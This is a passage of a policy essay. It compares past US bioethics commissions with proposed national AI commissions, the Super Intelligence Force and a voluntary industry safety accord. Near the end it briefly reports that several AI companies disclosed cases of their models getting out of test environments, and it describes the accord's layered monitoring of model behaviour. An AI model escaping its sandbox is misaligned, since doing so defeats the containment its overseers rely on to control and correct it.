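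A week later, in *Reason as Our Guide*, Blackburn and Rowley (2004) criticized two of the council's reports in detail and said the council had declined revisions they requested. *Beyond Therapy*, on using biotechnology to improve healthy people, quoted a researcher who said the real goal of ageing research was to keep people alive forever, and the council turned down a request to add more typical views. The report also gave the impression that longer lives would come with lower fertility, although the scientific literature showed no necessary link. In *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*, Blackburn and Rowley thought the council had obscured how much better scientists understood embryonic stem cells than most adult ones. This mattered politically because opponents of embryo research hoped adult cells could replace embryonic ones.

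These complaints are specific and look serious. But they concern how the council presented the science, and neither report recommended any law or policy.

Kass had replied to the broader charge two days earlier in the Washington Post's *We Don’t Play Politics with Science* (2004), calling the accusations of stacking "malicious and false". He said that the cloning report had made strong arguments on both sides and that the council had issued a unanimous document on the state of stem cell research. He also told Zorich (2004), in *A Bush Bioethics Brawl*, that the council was "diverse by design". The claim of unanimity was awkward because Blackburn and Rowley attacked the stem cell document in print that same week.

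The evidence of a political dismissal is stronger for Blackburn than for May. Kass said that May had asked to leave. Reason's *Leon Kass Learns to Spin* suggested, only as a guess, that the White House had pushed him out, perhaps for criticizing Bush's Medicare drug plan. Slate noted that May was 76 and hard to classify politically, and doubted that he had been purged, but concluded that Blackburn had "almost certainly" lost her seat because of her views.

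That is probably right. Blackburn reports no explanation beyond the wish to make changes, and she thought all three new members were closer to Kass than she or May had been. However, Rowley and Gazzaniga kept their seats, so the White House did not remove everyone who disagreed. Even *Lament for a Bioethics Council*, a sympathetic article in First Things, conceded that Bush's appointees had been ideologically biased.

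Removing Blackburn damaged the council's reputation among scientists. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *President's Council on Bioethics* cited the parts of the Federal Advisory Committee Act that require balanced membership and protect advisers from improper influence. *Taking the Stem Cell Debate to the Public* (Zon, Zoloth and Kadereit, 2004) said the council had become "irrelevant to the scientific community". According to BioEdge's *Sacked biologist fires another volley*, Blackburn warned that researchers might refuse to advise the government if they expected officials to manipulate their work.

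Even so, the council did not always give social conservatives what they wanted. When it published a report on reproductive technologies later that spring, a spokeswoman for the Family Research Council told Christianity Today that the group was "completely disappointed". She thought the report implied that Congress could deal with cloning to produce children separately from cloning for research. Kass answered that the council's earlier call for a moratorium still stood.

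### The closure of 2009 and the empty years since

The Obama administration shut the council down in June 2009, before its term ended. The official reasons were that the council was too philosophical and that Obama wanted a body that would reach consensus on practical policy options. Joseph Meaney of the National Catholic Bioethics Center, in *Bring Back the President’s Council on Bioethics*, suspects another motive. He thinks Obama resented criticism from council members after he lifted restrictions on funding for embryonic stem cell research.

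Meaney offers no direct evidence for this, and the official description of the council was accurate. Kass himself had said that he was not looking for consensus. But a president who only wanted more practical advice could have appointed a new chairman and given the council new instructions. Closing it also removed all of Bush's appointees at once. The First Things lament called the decision regrettable but neither surprising nor unprecedented, because the winner of an election gets to choose.

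Some conservatives expected the next commission to be just as one-sided, and First Things' *Storm Warning* (2009) repeated the old "stacked deck" accusation, this time against Obama. Some bioethicists were openly pleased by the change. Johnson, in *A NEW Presidential Commission on Bioethics*, joked that Robert George and William Hurlbut, two of Bush's more conservative appointees, would not be on anyone's shortlist. Edmund Pellegrino, who had succeeded Kass as chairman, however, declined to criticize the new commission when Giordano interviewed him in *Foni phronimos* (2010), a year after Bush's council closed.

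Meaney also claims that Obama created his commission "largely to rubber stamp" his policies. He gives no examples, though the charge fits his claim that Obama apologized for the Guatemala experiments before the commission investigated them. The same complaint would apply to NBAC, whose cloning report came after Clinton's funding ban. But the government did not adopt everything Obama's commission proposed, for example on research injuries. None of the commission's ten reports was about embryos or abortion, where a rubber stamp would have been most useful to the president, and Obama had already changed the stem cell policy without a commission.

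Presidents Trump and Biden appointed no general bioethics commission. In *Dear Mr. President* (2017), Klugman speculated that Trump might have confused bioethics with the government offices that enforce conflict-of-interest rules, or might not have been interested in it. Neither president seems to have given a public reason, so it is fair to say that they neglected the commissions, but not that they set out to avoid unwelcome advice.

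The Trump administration did set up a narrower board to review proposals for research on fetal tissue from abortions. The board met once, in July 2020, and advised NIH to reject 13 of 14 grant applications. Reed (2020), in *A Biased Science Board Threatens Future Fetal Tissue Research*, called the process "rigged from the start". NIH disbanded the board in 2021 under Biden, and Meaney condemned the closure as a loss of ethical oversight. Opponents of the Bush and Obama bodies had made similar complaints. A president's critics usually see his appointments as political, and his supporters see his successor's decision to close the body the same way.

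### Agreement or stated disagreement?

Capron argues that a commission should try hard to agree, because its only real power is persuasion and it persuades better when it is unanimous. He thinks a good report can set out every opposing position in full and still end with conclusions that all the members share. His evidence is how the 1980s commission came to agree on life support.

Kass thought this kind of agreement would be false on some questions. The cloning report warned against burying differences "in search of a spurious consensus", and Kass expected its arguments to outlast its recommendations. Some advocates of an AI commission now cite his council as their model.

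If the aim is to change policy, the record supports Capron's view. The six reports that most clearly changed law or practice all came from commissions that looked for agreement. The cloning report changed no federal law, and because it made two recommendations, senators on either side could quote the council in support.

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to Kass, because his council began with cloned embryos, whereas the 1980s commission covered almost every bioethical controversy of its day except abortion. Even when all of his council's voting members wanted a law against cloning to produce children, Congress did not pass one.

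A published dissent can also influence the law years later. David Louisell, the anti-abortion law professor on the National Commission, argued in his dissent that a fetus about to be aborted should have the same protection from research as one whose mother planned to give birth. The rules that followed allowed an advisory board to waive the protections. According to the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, the government used the waiver to test a diagnostic instrument on women in Los Angeles who were planning abortions, and the test killed some of the fetuses. The institute says this prompted Congress to write Louisell's principle into law in 1985.

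Louisell set out his objection while most of his colleagues agreed on rules that the government adopted within months. People who had served on the National Commission told Gray that it succeeded partly because it was willing to print dissents instead of settling for a bland consensus.

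## Who wants a similar commission for AI, and what would it do?

Since 2022, bioethicists, conservative scholars and members of both parties have proposed national commissions to advise on AI, borrowing different things from the bioethics commissions. A group that included former commission members and staff wanted to revive the old model and have it cover AI too. Others wanted a council like the one Leon Kass chaired under President George W. Bush, to debate what AI is for. Three members of the House wanted a commission to design regulation. The Cruz–Warnock bill, S. 5130, is closest to the Bush council in its aims, but Congress would choose most of the members. President Trump has set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of serving officials with a rather different job.

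### A bioethics commission with AI added

The leadership of the National Academy of Sciences convened a working group on the subject in 2022. Its eight members included Alexander Capron, the staff director of the 1980s President's Commission, and Rebecca Dresser, who had sat on the Bush council. In *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, Wolf, Charo and colleagues asked President Biden to appoint a new commission and listed AI among its possible topics, along with the pandemic, health inequities, gene editing and climate change.

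Their interest in AI was mostly medical. They worried that algorithms built on unrepresentative data would carry racial bias into research and care, and would undermine the decisions that doctors and patients make together. They also thought regulators would struggle to check algorithms that keep changing as people use them. The group recommended a traditional bioethics commission with a few added members who understood the technology, and such a commission could study these problems. But the paper does not cover general-purpose AI systems. Biden did not create the commission, which would have depended on an executive order, so a later president could have closed it.

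### A council on the Bush model

M. Anthony Mills, who directs a technology center at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank, made a more ambitious proposal. In *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis in November 2023, he argued that politicians of both parties turn to regulation too quickly. Regulators ask whether a system is safe and whether people apply it fairly, which are questions about means. Mills also wanted a debate about ends, such as whether engineers should try to replace human intelligence or build tools that assist it. He thought federal agencies were the wrong place for that debate because their moral vocabulary is too narrow.

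Mills proposed a presidential council with AI practitioners, mathematicians, philosophers and psychologists. It would give practical advice, but its members would not have to agree. He admired the Bush council for the depth of its discussions and did not cite any law or policy that it had changed. He also described its vote on research cloning as seven in favor and ten opposed. This omits the three members who wanted only a moratorium, which is the kind of middle position such a council should reveal.

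AEI has since set up a private version under Mills, with 19 members. In the council's founding statement, *Off-Loading Ourselves*, Boyd puts the question of who we are and hope to become ahead of the question of what to do about AI. The members include an Air Force officer, a computer scientist and Nita Farahany, a law professor who served on the Obama commission. Seven members work at Catholic universities, and none works for a frontier AI company. A private council can start without waiting for Congress or the president, but no agency has to give it information.

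### A commission to design regulation

The *National AI Commission Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced in June 2023, would have done almost the opposite of what Mills wanted. Its commission would have had to recommend "a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" within about 14 months of the bill becoming law. It would also have issued an interim report halfway through, with any urgent proposals, and updated its advice a year after the final report.

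Each party would have chosen ten of the 20 members. The president would have appointed eight, four of them from lists supplied by the other party's leaders in Congress. Members could come from technical fields, civil society, industry and labor, or government, and none of these groups could hold a majority.

An evenly split board wrecked the congressional bioethics committee in 1989. The proposed AI commission was less likely to fail this way, because party leaders would have filled most of the seats without needing the other side's agreement. But the members could still have tied ten to ten over what to recommend. Congress never passed the bill.

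### What S. 5130 would create

Senators Cruz and Warnock introduced the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act on 23 July 2026. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The bill would create a United States Commission on Human Dignity in the legislative branch. In its one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee promises a national conversation about AI and human dignity, "much like previous bioethics commissions". The commission would study the "bioethical implications" of AI, robotics, biotechnology, neurotechnology and new clinical technologies, and would watch federal science programs and proposed regulations for threats to human dignity. It would hold public hearings and report every year to the president and two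 congressional committees. Individual members could publish dissents.

The National Commission had to work out its own ethical principles, but the bill would give the proposed commission a position to start from. It instructs the commission to defend the dignity of the human person, "unique, embodied, and endowed with a rational and moral nature", whatever that person's abilities or condition. Many philosophers would dispute parts of this definition, and the word "embodied" seems to settle in advance that an AI system cannot have this kind of dignity. A commissioner who disagreed could write a dissent, but it would contradict the commission's charter.

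The bill also instructs the commission to encourage humility about "technological mastery over human nature". It does not specifically mention the risk that developers might lose control of a frontier AI system, or that someone might use one to build a weapon. The commission could probably address those risks under its general duty to advise on the ethics and policy of emerging technologies, but it would not have to.

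### Who would control the commission?

The president would appoint five of the 17 members and Congress the other 12. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would each appoint four, two on the recommendation of the minority leader in the same chamber. The chairs and senior minority members of the two committees would appoint one each. Congress's seats would therefore split six to six between the parties, even when different parties control the House and the Senate. The table assumes the president appoints only members of his or her own party, which the bill allows.

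| Who appoints | Seats | President's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Senate majority leader | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speaker of the House | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaders of the two committees | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 6 |

Nine members make a quorum, so the president's party, with 11 seats, could hold a meeting and take votes with nobody from the other party present. It could also keep the commission from meeting by leaving those seats empty, since the other six members could not form a quorum. A president acting alone could not do this, because Congress's twelve appointees would be enough for a quorum. The bill also lets the commission work with vacancies, which Congress's 1980s committee could not do.

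This is the worst case. Commissioners do not always vote with the people who chose them, as when the Bush council split on research cloning.

Members would serve five-year terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. That would make it harder for a White House to drop a member over their views, as Bush's probably did with Elizabeth Blackburn. The disadvantage is that the first appointments would matter a great deal. If Congress passed the same text in 2027, most of the original members would still be serving when the commission closed on 1 October 2032. President Trump would choose five of them, and the president who takes office in 2029 might never choose any.

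The members would elect their own chair, as the National Commission's members did. The chair would hire the staff, but only with the approval of the two congressional committees. This approval requirement could be a serious weakness, because both of the most successful bioethics commissions relied heavily on their staff, and a hostile committee could delay the appointment of an executive director for months.

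### Money and powers

The bill authorizes $2 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2031 but nothing for the commission's final year. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The 1980s President's Commission spent less than $4 million in a little over three years. Consumer prices are now roughly three and a half times as high, so this comes to at most about $14 million in today's money, or a little over $4 million a year. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 estimate for a commission with 12 staff also comes to a little over $4 million a year. S. 5130 would provide about half as much for a larger commission with a wider range of subjects, from brain implants to frontier AI. That would probably pay for five or six staff.

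Federal agencies would have to give the commission information if the chair or a majority of the members asked for it. The commission could invite private companies, which hold most of the detailed evidence about frontier AI, to testify, but it could not require them to come or to hand over test results.

Agencies would not have to respond to the commission's recommendations either, because S. 5130 gives it no action-forcing authority. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), by a student team at Stanford Law School, compares four kinds of public body that might oversee AI in policing and the courts. The team found that advisory committees are quick to set up but tend to have too few staff and to suffer from political turnover. They also concluded that a body without binding powers can have real influence if agencies must answer it, and pointed to the Government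 Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The paper covers a narrower subject than frontier AI, but its argument for requiring agencies to respond applies just as well to S. 5130.

Because S. 5130 would place the commission in the legislative branch, the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act probably would not apply. The bill requires public hearings, but the members could deliberate entirely in private, which the National Commission's members could not.

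### Supporters and critics

In States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), Vardit Ravitsky, president of the Hastings Center for Bioethics, a research institute, said she was "fully in favor" of the commission. She thinks a new technology works better when principles are agreed in advance, and gave the example of medicine, where patients may need to know when AI has helped with their care. But she wants AI developers and others from the private sector to take part, because the members will need to understand the technology. The bill would allow this, since it lists "technology" among the fields for members, but it reserves no seats for developers. It also leaves the commission to write its own conflict-of-interest policy, which would matter a great deal if a member worked for an AI company.

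Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, worried that the commission could end up "fairly partisan" because one party controlled the whole federal government. He is right about the risk, but it comes from the president's five seats, since control of Congress doesn't affect the totals. His other worry was that the focus on bioethics leaves out what most people associate with AI and human dignity, including lost jobs, deepfakes and online bots. It also leaves out the environmental and economic effects of data centers. The commission could stretch "dignity" to cover unemployment, but any member who wanted to avoid the subject could point to the word "bioethical" in the bill.

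Some of the warmest support has come from conservative bioethicists. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *New bipartisan proposal recognizes the urgent need for ethical leadership* (2026) welcomed the bill as a revival of the Bush council's tradition. Two former members of that council, Gilbert Meilaender and William Hurlbut, are scholars at the center's institute. This support is not purely partisan, since Warnock is a Democrat and a Baptist pastor, but some of the Bush council's opponents would probably also oppose a commission that looked like its successor.

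Wesley J. Smith of the Discovery Institute, another conservative supporter, is less hopeful about what the commission could achieve. In National Review's *New Bill Proposes to Establish a “Commission on Human Dignity”*, he asked how members ranging from followers of the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer to Catholic bioethicists could reach agreement, and doubted that the conclusions of a narrower group would be worth much. He also expected powerful interests to defeat any advice that threatened them. He still supports the bill, mainly because public hearings might start a useful debate. He complained that Trump had shown "zero leadership" on the moral questions.

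### Would it delay binding rules?

A commission can give legislators an excuse to wait. Mills expected most critics of his own council to be people who wanted stronger federal action and would find the council too weak. To try to avoid this problem, the sponsors of the National AI Commission Act declared at the start of their bill that it should not stop Congress from passing other AI laws in the meantime. The declaration would have had no legal force, but supporters of regulation could have quoted it. S. 5130 contains no such declaration, although it would not prevent Congress from acting either.

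How much a commission delayed legislation would depend on whether Congress was otherwise ready to act. In the autumn of 2026 the White House was resisting new safety rules, so S. 5130 would probably have delayed little federal action. The risk is greater later on, because a future Congress close to a deal could decide to wait for the next report from a commission that reports every year until 2032. The House bill's short deadlines protected against this better than its declaration did.

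### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows an executive order that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* adds that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress.

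Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. His three vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and the defense and treasury secretaries also serve. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Sacks advise from outside the government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

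Clayton said the Force would report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. The report will also cover how the government handles disclosure of security breaches. Recommendations on what agencies can do under their existing powers will follow. Under its charter, the Force must plan for threats to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Clayton had already rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September.

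The Force has advantages that no bioethics commission had. Its members run agencies and can act on their own conclusions, and they can presumably see classified information. But they work for the president whose policy they are reviewing, so outsiders have little reason to treat their report as independent advice. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and AI companies, though consultation alone would not give them a vote. The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts groups whose members are all federal employees, so the Force can probably meet in private, but its two outside advisers may complicate this.

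### What hold does the government have over AI companies?

The federal government now relies mostly on promises, contracts and voluntary testing to oversee AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order invoked the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to regulate AI, but Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. His administration has also tried to limit what states can do. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI innovation and security lists a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with varying state laws.

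The main promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use.
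- A separate internal team makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three.

The signatories also said their models should not break into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. The outside audits could be a real improvement if the companies keep their word. But the accord creates no legal requirements, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it only "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

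Contracts give the government more control. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the military and intelligence agencies must make sure the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling AI systems that the military depends on. These terms can change what a company sells to the government, but not necessarily what it sells to everyone else.

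Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, test their models before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. A commission under S. 5130 could ask the center what it had learned, though confidentiality terms might limit what the center could share.

None of this resembles the threat of losing federal research grants, which made universities adopt the National Commission's rules. Frontier developers raise most of their money privately. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time of the accord.
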